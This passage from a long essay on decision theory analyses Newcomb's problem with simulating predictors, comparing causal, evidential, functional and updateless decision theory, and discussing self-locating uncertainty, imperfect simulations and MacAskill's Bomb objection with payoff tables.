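With transparent boxes, however, w depends on what she is going to do. If she is sure to take one box, the simulated agent and the real agent both see a full box, so w is ½ and taking one box gains $499,000. If she is sure to take both, the predictor leaves the real box empty and only the simulated agent sees the million, so on seeing it she can infer that she is the simulation. Taking one box would then cost her nothing and put $1,000,000 in the real box. Deciding to take both boxes therefore gives her a conclusive reason to change her mind. This doesn't happen with a closed box, because the real and simulated agents see the same thing whatever they decide.

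The simulation also gives EDT a verdict, which it lacked with a perfect predictor, because a simulated agent can see a full box and take both. An agent who sees a full box and takes both must be simulated, and the real agent will get $1,000. If she takes only one, the real agent will get $1,000,000, so EDT recommends taking one box.

EDT still recommends taking one box if the predictor sometimes errs. Suppose the simulation is exact, but a careless assistant fills the box wrongly one time in a hundred. On the thirder's way of counting, an EDT agent who sees a full box expects the real agent to get about $995,000 if she takes one box and about $21,000 if she takes both. In the earlier case, EDT recommended taking both boxes, however rare the mistakes were, only because the agent knew she was real.

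The predictor only simulates the agent in front of a full box, so someone who sees an empty box knows that she is real and takes both boxes. CDT and EDT agents therefore follow the same conformist policy that FDT and UDT recommend.

The agreement extends beyond the usual amounts of money. Suppose the small box held $600,000. An agent sure to take one box would think she was equally likely to be real or simulated. One-boxing costs $600,000 if she is real and gains only $400,000 if she is simulated, so she would switch to taking both. But an agent sure to take both would again infer that she was simulated and would switch back. The only stable policy is to take one box with probability 5/6. She then gives probability 5/11 to being real, and the two options are equally good by CDT's standards. If the real and simulated agents' random devices work independently, this is also the best policy to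 choose in advance, with an expected payoff of about $1,016,667, compared with $1,000,000 for always taking one box on seeing the million.

### Stable policies that do badly

This agreement between CDT and advance planning follows from a general result. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) covers agents who can't remember their earlier actions and who assign probabilities as thirders do, a method also called the self-indication assumption (SIA). For such agents, the policy that UDT would choose always passes CDT's test, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it at any single choice.

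Taylor also shows that a policy can pass CDT's test without being the best one. The test considers changing only one choice at a time, so it can miss an improvement that requires changing several choices together. In Neal's example with three simulations, suppose an agent is certain that every version of her takes both boxes. If she is simulated, she can't change the majority by herself. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. So every version takes both, and the real agent leaves with $1,000. EDT can more easily recommend the better policy if she treats her policy as evidence of what the others will do.

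Cooper and colleagues extend the positive half of Taylor's result to predictors that don't run simulations. They ask when the agent can model a forecast as if it came from sampling her choices. She can do so exactly if the probability of each forecast is a polynomial in her own choice probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. If the forecast merely varies smoothly with her probabilities, she can still find beliefs about where she is that make the best advance policy pass CDT's test. The method needs at least a continuous relationship, which Nozick's original rule lacks because the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes, even with only a tiny chance of two-boxing. In some discontinuous cases, no reasonable beliefs of this kind would make the best advance policy pass the test.

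Their examples also show how weak the test can be. In one version of a prisoner's dilemma between twins, three policies pass it, including the best and the worst available.

### Which boxes the simulated agent sees

When the boxes are transparent, it also matters which arrangement the predictor simulates. An agent who sees an arrangement that the predictor never simulates can be sure she is real. The table applies CDT's test to three of the earlier rules, assuming a perfect predictor and simulated agents who care about the real agent.

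| Rule | Who might see a full box | Who might see an empty box | What passes CDT's test | Real agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-box rule | Simulated or real agent | Real agent only | One box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 |
| Empty-box rule | Real agent only | Simulated or real agent | Both if full, one if empty | $1,001,000 |
| Two-question rule | Simulated or real agent | Simulated or real agent | Always one box, or always both | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |

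Under the empty-box rule, a CDT agent who sees the million knows that she is real and takes everything. If she sees an empty box, she may be the simulation, so she leaves the $1,000 behind to get the real box filled. This makes her a rebel, and rebelling is the best policy under that rule.

Under the two-question rule, the predictor fills the box only if both simulated agents take just one box. If each expects the other to take both, neither can get it filled alone. Always taking both boxes therefore passes the test, although always taking one would earn a thousand times as much. Self-locating uncertainty gives a CDT agent a reason to one-box, but it doesn't guarantee that she and her counterparts will coordinate.

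Dawn Drescher compared regimes like these and asked how likely the agent is to be simulated in each. When the predictor simulates both arrangements, there are two simulated agents and one real one, so the chance is ⅔ before the agent looks. An agent who always takes one box can rule out being the simulated agent with the empty box once she sees the million, and the chance falls to ½.

Drescher also describes a predictor that stops as soon as a simulated choice fits the arrangement shown in the simulation. Suppose it is equally likely to start with either arrangement. For an agent who always takes one box, it runs one simulation if it starts with a full box and two if it starts with an empty one. Before looking, a thirder puts the chance of being simulated at 3/5, and a halfer puts it at 7/12. A thousand times as much money depends on the simulated choice as on the real one, so this difference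 is too small to matter.

### Does accurate prediction need a simulation?

A reader of Aaronson's post, Wolfgang, objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, for which a small part of the brain might be enough. Aaronson answered that a person could base that choice on any memory or feeling, so the predictor has to be ready for all of them. Another reader doubted that people have the mental capacity to choose this way.

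Aaronson's answer works for a predictor that has to be right about everybody, including people who count letters, but it is weaker for any particular person. Someone who has defended one-boxing for twenty years is easy to predict, even for an acquaintance without a computer. Wolfgang pointed out that the argument itself could make prediction easier. If it became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether a person knew and accepted it. The people it persuaded would then have the least reason to think anyone was simulating them.

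Neal concedes that a predictor can do fairly well with statistics. His claim is about accuracies such as 99.99%, where the predictor also has to be right about people whose choice depends on whether a particular memory surfaces, or on whether a pencil breaks while they are calculating. In 2006 he argued that anyone who thinks a predictor could be this accurate without simulation or backward causation should at least hint at how. This demand is reasonable if the predictor faces a varied group of people, but it has less force if we simply stipulate that the predictor is accurate, as in most statements of the problem.

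The argument still works if the agent thinks a simulation is unlikely. Suppose she expects to take one box on seeing the million, and gives probability s to the predictor's having run a conscious simulation of her in front of a full box. A thirder's probability of being real is 1/(1 + s), which is below 0.999 if s is more than about 0.001. A halfer's is 1 − s/2, which is below 0.999 if s is more than 0.002. So on either view, she should take one box under CDT if she gives such a simulation a chance of more than one in 500.

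Physics might prevent an exact simulation. The no-cloning theorem rules out making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, treats it as an open scientific question whether this or anything else in physics prevents an outsider from copying and predicting a human brain. Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle measure a brain well enough to create a conscious being much like the participant, but that for some people this being and the participant would often choose differently. Unpredictable brains would cast doubt on whether a near-perfect predictor could exist, but the argument is only about what such a predictor would have to do if it did.

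Neal notes that an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy exactly. He leaves open whether the right choice for such an AI is the same as for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

### Would the simulation be conscious?

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On that view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person thinks and feels as she does. Someone who rejects functionalism can say the simulation is a "zombie", which behaves like a person but has no experiences. She knows that she has experiences, so she knows she is not the simulation. Neal thinks she should then treat the prediction as she would one based on statistics, and take both boxes.

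Leong reaches a similar conclusion without denying that machines can be conscious. He argues that to predict an agent's choice, the predictor may need to simulate only the parts of her mind that make the decision, not everything that makes her who she is. He thinks people who say the agent might be inside the simulation are confused. This is a strong objection to the inference from "the predictor has an accurate model of me" to "I may be that model". It conflicts with Aaronson's claim that no part of a person can safely be treated as irrelevant to her decision. Which of them is right may depend on how the particular person decides.

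An agent who accepts Leong's objection still gains little from it. Suppose she sees a full box and reasons, "I am having experiences, so I am real, so I should take both." A good model of her decision-making produces the same choice, whether or not it has experiences, so the predictor leaves the real box empty. With a perfect predictor and the full-box rule, a real agent who would reason this way never sees a full box. A causal theorist can reply that the reasoning is correct whenever a real person uses it. This is the familiar disagreement about whether a choice can be rational if people who make it end up poor, and self-locating uncertainty no longer helps to resolve it.

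Cooper and colleagues suggest that the argument may not need conscious simulations, because whether an agent should identify with something might depend only on how that thing behaves. If the prediction is bound to match her act, she might treat it as a copy of herself and give some probability to being it. This makes the argument apply much more widely, but it also makes it harder to believe. Although it is easy to imagine being a simulated person who wrongly thinks she is real, it is unclear what it would mean to be an entry in the predictor's notes.

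FDT avoids the difficulty because the agent doesn't need to ask whether she is the simulation. Her output determines both her act and the prediction, whereas in the simulation argument she affects only one of them, depending on which agent she is. Neal thinks that FDT is unnecessary when the simulation is conscious, since CDT already recommends one box, and that FDT may recommend both boxes when the predictor uses statistics. That leaves models that reproduce an agent's reasoning without being conscious, and Neal says it is hard to know whether any exist. If Leong is right, they do exist, and they are the cases in which FDT and CDT still disagree.

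### Would the simulation care?

A simulated agent gets no money, and the predictor will presumably switch her off soon after she chooses. If she cares only about herself, she doesn't care what the real agent finds. She should then choose as if she were real, since her choice affects what she wants only if she is. With a closed box, CDT again recommends taking both boxes, while EDT still recommends taking one.

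Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulated agent has almost the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that she isn't the real one. He also doubts that the attitude is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cares only about her present self, and not about anyone else however similar, should not care about her own future self either. An egoist can answer that her future self will grow out of her present one, whereas the real agent and the simulation are separate people who share a past. Neal's argument shows that indifference would be unusual, but probably not that it would be irrational.

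His 2006 paper solves this more simply by supposing that the agent had always meant to give the money to a good cause, which benefits equally whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. Aaronson likewise stipulates that even a simulated agent aims to maximise the real one's earnings. Either assumption makes the premise true, but someone who wants to know what a selfish person should do can fairly reject both.

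Neal also mentions the worry that if the predictor can simulate people this well, perhaps there is no real participant and nobody will ever be paid. He sets this aside. Both choices would then earn nothing, so the possibility doesn't favour either.

Selfishness matters particularly when the boxes are transparent. A caring agent who is sure to take both boxes infers from the full box that she is simulated, which gives her a reason to take one. A selfish agent can infer the same, but she has no such reason, because nothing she does as a simulation matters to her. Any chance that she is real favours taking both, so a selfish CDT agent can settle on doing so. If the predictor is perfect, EDT again gives no verdict, because a selfish agent has to ask what she would get if she were real, saw the million and took both boxes, and the probability of that is still zero.

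## Imperfect simulations and agents who can recognise them

In most of the simulations considered so far, the simulated agent thought exactly as the real one would, and neither could tell which she was. In a cruder simulation, the simulated agent might choose differently from the real one or notice that something was wrong. The phrase "a gap between simulation and reality" could describe these flaws, but it could also describe a flawless simulation of a situation that never happens.

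### Flawed copies and unreal scenarios

Let π be the real agent's policy and π′ the simulated agent's. The predictor shows the simulated agent an observation o\* and forecasts π′(o\*), while the real agent observes o and takes the action π(o). There is a gap if o can differ from o\*. The simulation lacks fidelity if π′ differs from π.

In Gary Drescher's transparent problem, someone who always takes both boxes never sees the $1,000,000 that her simulation saw, even when the simulation is an exact copy of her.

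Suppose the box is closed and the predictor's scanner misreads one memory. The simulated agent remembers an argument for one-boxing that the real agent has forgotten, so she takes one box and the real agent takes both. Both face the same closed box beside the same $1,000, so their choices differ only because the copy is inaccurate.

Flaws in the simulated surroundings can open a gap as well, if the agent could notice them and act on the difference.

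Even an exact simulation can face a different problem from the real agent. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), an online post, discusses Newcomb's Revenge, a case the blogger Bentham's Bulldog raised against FDT. A predictor called Omicron offers the agent $1,000 to take or leave, and adds $1,000,000 if she would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Omicron finds out by simulating her in front of Omega's boxes. If the simulated agent believes she is facing Omega, an FDT agent takes one box in the simulation and ends up with $1,000 in reality, while a CDT agent takes both boxes and ends up with $1,001,000.

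The post replies that this works only because Omicron deceives the simulated agent, and that another predictor could use the same deception to reward simulated one-boxing. An FDT agent who knew the whole set-up would take both boxes in the simulation too. A reader objected that giving the simulated agent this knowledge would tell her she is simulated, which would make her useless for predicting real behaviour.

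A reply in the discussion considered an agent who only suspects that she is in a simulation. Suppose only $1,000 is at stake in Omega's problem, while Omicron pays $1 billion for two-boxing in that problem. An FDT agent who thinks either predictor might be simulating her takes both of Omega's boxes, though she would take one if Omega were the only predictor. Her best choice in a situation therefore depends on which predictors might be simulating it, no matter how exact their simulations are.

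### How errors affect the four policies

An agent who chooses her policy beforehand needs to know how often the forecast is wrong, but not why. For example, Cooper and colleagues describe a coin-tossing predictor that is right only 75% of the time even though its simulations are exact.

They also describe an unreliable copy. Dorothea, who faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, takes a drug that has a 20% chance of confusing her so that she chooses at random. If she would cooperate with probability p without the drug, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1 after taking it. Consulting an exact copy of her 80% of the time and tossing a coin otherwise would give the same probability. If she would firmly choose one option with a clear head, a predictor that relied on the drugged Dorothea would be right about that choice 90% of the time.

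Even a twin who is just less decisive can fit this pattern. In one version, the twin cooperates five times in six if Dorothea always does, and once in six if Dorothea never does. If Dorothea cooperates with some probability in between, the twin behaves exactly as if she polled three perfect copies of Dorothea and went against the majority one time in six. So we can't tell from the frequency of errors whether the copy was poor or something went wrong afterwards.

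Suppose a predictor using the full-box rule has probability R of correctly predicting what the agent would do on seeing a full box, whatever her policy.

| What the agent would do | Expected payoff | R = 0.5003 | R = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full, one if empty | $1,000,000R | $500,300 | $750,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty (conformist) | $999,000R + $1,000 | $500,800 | $750,250 |
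| Both if full, one if empty (rebel) | $1,001,000(1 − R) | $500,200 | $250,250 |
| Both if full, both if empty | $1,001,000 − $1,000,000R | $500,700 | $251,000 |

Always taking one box beats always taking both when R is above 0.5005, just as it does with a closed box. The conformist beats someone who always takes both when

999,000R + 1,000 > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R,

that is, when R is above about 0.50025. Her threshold is lower because she gives up the $1,000 only when the large box is full, which near R = ½ is about half the time. Between the two thresholds, the conformist's policy is the best of the four, but always taking one box is worse than always taking both. With a perfect predictor, the conformist ties with someone who always takes one box, and any chance of error puts her ahead.

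An inexact simulation might also be more accurate for one kind of agent than the other. For example, it might miss the last-minute doubts that lead some people to take both boxes. Let R₁ be its accuracy for people who always take one box and R₂ its accuracy for people who always take both. Always taking one box is then better if the average of R₁ and R₂ is above 0.5005, a condition Neal finds in Lewis's work on the prisoner's dilemma.

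Neal wonders whether supporters of EDT would really take one box if R₁ were 0.2 and R₂ were 0.9. One-boxing would then yield $200,000 on average and two-boxing $101,000, but one-boxers would give up a certain $1,000 despite an 80% chance that the box they take is empty.

### Why a copy of a person would be inexact

A predictor that simulates a person has to finish before she starts to deliberate. Neal notes that if its computer were too slow, it could in theory slow down time for her by placing her in a strong gravitational field. The simulation has to include everything in the room where she decides, because her surroundings affect her thoughts. The room also has to block all outside influences.

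If the world obeyed classical physics, a perfect simulation would be possible in principle. The predictor could measure the position and velocity of every molecule with unlimited precision, without disturbing her, and calculate what would happen next. In quantum physics, it is the wave function that evolves deterministically, and the no-cloning theorem implies that nobody can duplicate it without disturbing it. Neal concludes that a perfect simulation is impossible even in principle, and adds that perfectly isolating the room may be impossible too.

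A correct forecast doesn't require a perfect copy, however. In 2006, Neal said only that prediction might be impossible if quantum effects are crucial to how the brain works. If thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, the predictor might measure those well enough. Neal guesses that some people would often choose differently from their simulations, because their decision might depend on details of their memories, or on the exact strength or timing of their reactions to what they see and feel. A slight error in the simulation could then lead to a different choice.

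Copying an artificial intelligence exactly makes the simulation perfect if its surroundings are also artificial, with no video from the outside world, for example. Even then, the gap remains, because the copy can face a full box that the original never sees.

### An agent who can tell

A person inside a crude simulation would probably recognise that it was a simulation. Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation that is good enough to fool the person inside it but only 70% accurate.

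When the box is closed, an agent who can recognise a simulation does best to take one box if she is simulated and both if she is real. The predictor sees the simulated agent take one box and fills the real box, so the real agent leaves with $1,001,000. Her ability to recognise simulations also turns a straight predictor into a counterfactual one, since only the simulated agent sees signs of a simulation.

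She has to be extremely good at this for it to pay. Suppose she judges her status correctly with probability r, whether she is real or simulated. The simulated agent takes one box with probability r, so that is also the probability that the real box is full. The real agent takes the extra $1,000 with probability r. Therefore:

Expected payoff = r × $1,000,000 + r × $1,000 = r × $1,001,000

Plain one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so the policy beats it only if r is above 1000/1001, or about 99.9001%. An agent who is right 99% of the time expects $990,990, which is $9,010 less than she would get by always taking one box, and an agent who is right 99.9% of the time still expects $1 less.

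If the agent mistakes the simulation for reality, she loses $1,000,000, but if she mistakes reality for the simulation, she loses only $1,000. A more cautious agent could take one box unless she sees some sign that she is real. Let t be the probability that the real agent sees the sign, and f the probability that the simulated agent does. Compared with always taking one box, this policy gains $1,000 × t on average and loses $1,000,000 × f, so she comes out ahead only if the sign is more than 1,000 times as likely in reality as in the simulation. If the sign never appears in the simulation, she gains by acting on it even if the real agent rarely notices it.

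CDT gives the same cutoff to an agent who starts with even odds of being simulated and wants the real agent to have the money, because a sign that strong lowers that chance below 1 in 1,001.

The predictor can respond by putting the sign into the simulation. One participant in the discussion of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that the agent then can't treat the sign as evidence that she is real. If she sees the same things in both cases, r can be at most ½, and her policy is worth $500,500. If an agent does tell the two cases apart, the predictor is wrong about her, because it forecasts one box and she takes two. A version of the problem that stipulates near-perfect accuracy for everyone therefore excludes her.

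### Pragmatic FDT

FDT requires the agent to know which other processes compute the same function as her decision procedure. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. Whether the two calculators compute the same function depends on what the sign means in that country, which nothing in the machines themselves determines. They compute different functions if the sign means "negative", but the same function if its absence does.

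The 2026 essay on pragmatic FDT sidesteps the question by asking only whether some relabelling makes two processes match. Let f be the rule that turns the agent's inputs into outputs, and g the rule for another process. The two match if there is a translation φ between their inputs and outputs such that

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹.

One can get g's answer by translating its input into f's terms, applying f, and translating the result back. The two calculators match because φ can add or remove the minus sign. The match only has to cover the inputs and outputs that matter for the decision.

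A pragmatic FDT agent starts with the rule CDT would give her, which assigns an act to every input she might receive. She then looks for processes in the world that probably match her own decision-making. For each match, she works out which rule would be best for her if the match holds, and how much more she could expect from it than from CDT's rule on the same assumption. She adopts the rule with the greatest expected advantage, or keeps CDT's if no rule has one.

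The comparison has to use what an agent would actually earn by following CDT. A CDT agent may expect to do reasonably well at rock-paper-scissors against a program that predicts her moves from patterns in her past play. An agent who notices that the program's predictions match her moves can see that she would do much worse than the CDT agent expects, and may prefer not to play.

The essay applies the procedure to a series of increasingly capable predictors.

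| Predictor | Pragmatic FDT's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English both | Take both | Her decision can't change her nationality |
| A shrewd judge of character | Usually take both | Her decision-making affects the judge's impression, but gut instinct is limited |
| Omega, with a full simulation | Take one | The simulated agent does whatever she does |
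| Omega, facing an agent who can recognise simulations | One if simulated, both if real | The simulated choice no longer has to match the real one |

The nationality case comes from MacAskill, who uses it to argue that FDT takes both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the case for FDT. The essay accepts this conclusion and says that a Scot who takes both boxes gets the best outcome. This is true only until so many Scots take both that the predictor stops filling their boxes.

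The example is also a weaker test than it seems, because a Scot can work out what is in her box, like the philosophy student who knows how her classmates choose. An EDT agent would therefore take both boxes too. The theories disagree only if the agent doesn't know what the prediction is based on. Neal describes a town of Norwegian and Italian settlers where a predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because it has seen church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A resident who doesn't know which of these it uses can still treat her choice as evidence of what was predicted, so EDT recommends taking one box, while Neal and pragmatic FDT recommend taking both.

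The essay's verdict on the shrewd judge is harder to accept. Suppose being genuinely willing to take one box raises the chance that the judge fills it by d. This willingness gains d × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so it pays whenever d is above 0.001. If the judge has any real insight, d should be well above that. Taking both is better only if the agent can seem willing without being so, and the essay notes that people often can't. It suggests that in Parfit's Hitchhiker, a traveller who can't fake trustworthiness may have to become willing to pay by dwelling on his gratitude to the driver.

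### Abrupt changes of verdict

MacAskill thinks it implausible that FDT's advice should switch suddenly as predictors become more sophisticated. He starts with a physical process that disposes people to take one box and also causes money to be in it, like the gene in medical versions of Newcomb's problem. FDT recommends taking both boxes in this case. He then adds a person who sees from the process that it will lead the agent to take one box, and who puts the money in. Since someone is now making a prediction, he expects FDT to recommend taking one box. But this person might understand what she is doing fully, partly or not at all, so the advice would have to switch at some level of understanding. He also imagines making the process itself gradually more like a predictor, until some tiny physical change switches FDT's advice.

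Pragmatic FDT has a good answer to the case with the added person. If she only reads a gene, the agent takes both boxes, as in the essay's gene example. This holds however well she understands her job. According to the essay, the advice can switch more than once along the series, and each switch comes where a useful match appears or changes.

Replies to MacAskill point out that a best choice can change suddenly even when everything behind it changes smoothly. Suppose the agent gives probability p to the predictor's being a perfect simulator, and otherwise thinks that the box's contents have nothing to do with her reasoning. Then:

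Gain from one-boxing = p × $999,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The advice switches at p = 0.001, where the two options are worth the same, so an agent who chooses the wrong option when p is close to that value loses almost nothing. One reply adds that CDT's advice can switch in the same way when someone slightly adjusts the coin that determines which of two causal structures the agent faces.

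This works when the agent is unsure what kind of predictor she faces, but MacAskill can stipulate that she knows every physical detail. If a process either computes her decision function or does not, a small physical change can raise the gain from one-boxing from −$1,000 to $999,000, and no such change seems important enough to justify that. The objection is therefore strong against a version of FDT that treats sameness of function as all or nothing.

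A defender could instead treat the connection as a matter of degree. In one reply to MacAskill, a Scot takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. Had she decided differently, the other readers might have too, which would shift the statistics a little, though perhaps not enough to change the forecast. An agent using pragmatic FDT can likewise weigh how probable a match is. The theory leaves the standards for recognising a match to ordinary human judgement, so two agents facing the same predictor may reasonably choose differently.

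## The Bomb problem and whether a predictor can leave a truthful note

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT, the Bomb problem from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, assumes a predictor that simulates the agent and errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. The agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Right is empty and costs $100 to take, while Left is free. The predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in Left if it forecast that the agent would take Right, and put nothing there if it forecast Left. The agent sees a bomb in Left, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. She also finds a note in which the predictor explains that it forecast Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

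| | Predictor forecast Right | Predictor forecast Left |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes Left | She burns to death | She pays nothing |
| Agent takes Right | She pays $100 | She pays $100 |

MacAskill adds that the agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction. Taking Left therefore can't earn her a reputation or a later reward.

### Why FDT goes Left

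A CDT agent takes Right, because the bomb is there whichever box she takes. An EDT agent does the same, because she can see the bomb. An FDT agent imagines her decision procedure outputting "Left" in this situation. The simulation would then have output "Left" too, so the Left box would almost certainly have been empty, and she would have kept her $100.

This reasoning assumes that the predictor simulated the agent in front of the bomb. Let ε be the predictor's error rate, and let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. If she would take Left despite the bomb, she sees a bomb only if the predictor errs. If she would take Right when she sees a bomb, she sees one unless the predictor errs. When it does err, Left is empty and she takes it for free.

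Expected cost of going Left on seeing the bomb = ε × D

Expected cost of going Right on seeing the bomb = (1 − ε) × $100

If ε is 10⁻²⁴, going Left is the cheaper policy unless D exceeds about $10²⁶. People take a far greater risk of dying whenever they cross a street to reach a shop.

The horror of the bomb makes the case hard to judge calmly, so one reply to MacAskill suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Going Left is then the cheaper policy whenever ε is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the predictor errs once in 20 cases, agents who go Left lose $50 on average and those who go Right lose $95. But one in 20 agents who go Left knowingly pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. That still seems odd, so the objection doesn't depend on the fear of burning or on an astronomically small error rate.

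MacAskill bases his objection to FDT on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent in Bomb knows that Left means death and that Right costs $100, so an FDT agent violates the principle by taking Left. One might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything. MacAskill answers that people are certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

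### Can the note tell the agent anything?

The essay on pragmatic FDT argues that a straight predictor could not have left an informative note:

1. A straight predictor does not visibly change the situation in response to its forecast.
2. The agent can see the note before she chooses.
3. A straight predictor must therefore decide whether to leave a note, and what to write in it, before it makes its forecast.
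4. Whether there is a bomb depends on the forecast.
5. The note is therefore the same whether or not there is a bomb, and gives the agent no information about it.
6. An informative note therefore requires a counterfactual predictor.

The argument works as far as step 5 if the boxes are closed. Suppose the predictor gives every agent, real or simulated, the same note claiming there is a bomb in Left. If the simulated agent reads it and goes Left, the predictor leaves that box empty. An agent who goes Left on reading the note should therefore infer that the note is almost certainly false. An EDT agent would also go Left, just as she takes one box in the standard Newcomb's problem. For an agent who goes Right, the note is almost always true, but it gives her no information, because she would have read the same note if Left had been empty.

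In MacAskill's version, however, the boxes are open, so the agent can see what the predictor did. The visible bomb in Left is enough to show that the predictor isn't straight, though the essay treats Bomb as a straight-predictor problem until the note comes in. The argument about the note matters only in versions where the agent has to rely on the note.

Step 6 also concludes too much. An informative note shows that the predictor isn't straight, but not that it's counterfactual. It could instead be a predictor that announces a forecast and has to be right about the choice that follows.

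### A predictor that searches for a true note

A participant in the online debate about Bomb described a predictor of this kind. It can write that it forecast Right and put a bomb in Left (the bomb note), or that it forecast Left and put nothing there (the safe note). It first simulates the agent reading the bomb note. If she goes Right, the note will be true, so the predictor uses it. Otherwise it simulates her reading the safe note, and uses that if she goes Left. If neither note would be true, it leaves no note and forecasts what she would do without one.

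The table shows the results for a predictor that makes no mistakes. The last column is for one that tries the safe note first.

| What the agent would do | Predictor tries the bomb note first | Predictor tries the safe note first |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the bomb note, Left after the safe note | Bomb note, pays $100 | Safe note, pays nothing |
| Left after either note | Safe note, pays nothing | Safe note, pays nothing |
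| Right after either note | Bomb note, pays $100 | Bomb note, pays $100 |
| Left after the bomb note, Right after the safe note | No note | No note |

If the predictor tries the bomb note first, the best policy is to go Left after either note. An agent with this policy who reads a bomb note should infer that either the predictor has made a mistake or she is the simulated agent on whom the predictor is testing the note. If she is real, the bomb is in Left, and under FDT she should still go Left.

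If the predictor tries the safe note first, it never needs to simulate what such an agent would do after a bomb note. She gains nothing by being willing to go Left and burn, so FDT recommends going Right if a bomb note ever appears. Whether an FDT agent survives can therefore depend on the order in which the predictor runs its simulations, which MacAskill doesn't specify.

### A predictor that simulates the agent without a note

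Suppose instead the predictor simulates the agent in front of two closed boxes with no note, decides whether to plant the bomb, and then writes a truthful note for the real agent. This predictor is counterfactual, because the real agent reads something the simulated agent did not. The note is informative, and anyone who reads it knows she is real.

An agent who would have gone Left without a note should infer from a bomb note that the predictor was wrong about her and that there is a bomb in Left. Since the forecast didn't depend on what she would do after reading the note, FDT recommends Right, as CDT and EDT do. Her policy of going Left without a note and Right after a bomb note costs her $100 once in a trillion trillion cases. An onlooker who saw her take Right would count the forecast as correct.

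A simpler case also shows that an accurate predictor with a truthful note need not be a problem for FDT. If the predictor ignored its simulation and planted a bomb for everyone, and agents knew this, FDT agents would go Right like everyone else, so the prediction of "Right" would nearly always be correct.

For MacAskill's objection to work, the predictor must predict what the agent would do on seeing the bomb or reading the bomb note. In the essay's simple example, the predictor simulates the agent reading the note, then leaves both the note and the bomb if she goes Right and neither if she goes Left. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, an online post from 2026, removes the note. In its version, called Bomb\*, the boxes are transparent and Omega has predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. Instead of a $100 charge, Right holds a glitter bomb that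 would take hours to clean up. FDT still recommends Left. The argument about the note is therefore a good criticism of how MacAskill states the problem, but it does not refute his objection.

Bomb\* has the same structure as the empty-box rule for transparent boxes, with the FDT agent in the rebel's position.

### If the agent might be simulated

Someone who would go Left in Bomb\* sees the bomb whenever the predictor simulates her, but in reality only once in a trillion trillion cases. If the simulation is conscious and she can't tell the difference, then when she sees the bomb she should be almost certain that she is simulated. Some defenders of FDT conclude that she should go Left.

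Bentham's Bulldog (2026) replies in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that a selfish simulation wouldn't care about the real agent anyway.

Even if she did care, self-locating uncertainty would help less here than it did with a full box. A CDT agent who is sure to go Left is almost certainly simulated, and going Left spares the real agent the bomb. But an agent who is sure to go Right is equally likely to be real or simulated, and a 50% chance of burning to death outweighs saving the real agent $100. Both policies therefore pass CDT's test.

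One commenter sympathetic to UDT accepted part of MacAskill's objection, agreeing that a selfish person should go Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking which person is the agent. Another commenter pointed out that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. The first replied that if she hadn't committed, she could still reasonably choose Right once she saw the bomb.

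### Judging the act or the policy

In the versions where FDT does recommend Left, the two sides disagree about whether to judge the agent's policy before she sees the bomb or to judge her act afterward.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), argues for the first view with a case of blackmail. A woman has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting how people will react, but not infallible. She will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone else. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because she is already being blackmailed and avoiding it "isn't on the table". He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement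 from neutral premises.

Bentham's Bulldog describes going Left in Bomb as setting oneself on fire "for no benefit". Supporters of FDT object that the benefit is a very high chance of never facing the bomb. Bentham's Bulldog replies that by the time the agent chooses, she knows that burning will not benefit her. He also gives a case in which everyone in the world is in a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes the agent only if it predicts, with 99.9% accuracy, that she will painfully cut off her leg thirty years after waking. Under FDT, she should cut it off, even though she has already been awake for thirty years and nothing can change that.

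The predictor's mistakes are rare, but that doesn't help FDT here, because nearly everyone who wakes up would cut off her leg. But each of them has had thirty years of waking life because of that disposition. This makes the case more like Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which the traveller pays for a rescue he has already received. People who think he should pay need a reason other than the size of the sacrifice to treat the leg differently.

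Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, defends judging the policy by the probabilities that define the problem. In Bomb, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who would go Left does better than one who would go Right. Demski compares an agent who complains about facing the rare exception to a gambler who makes a good bet and complains about losing.

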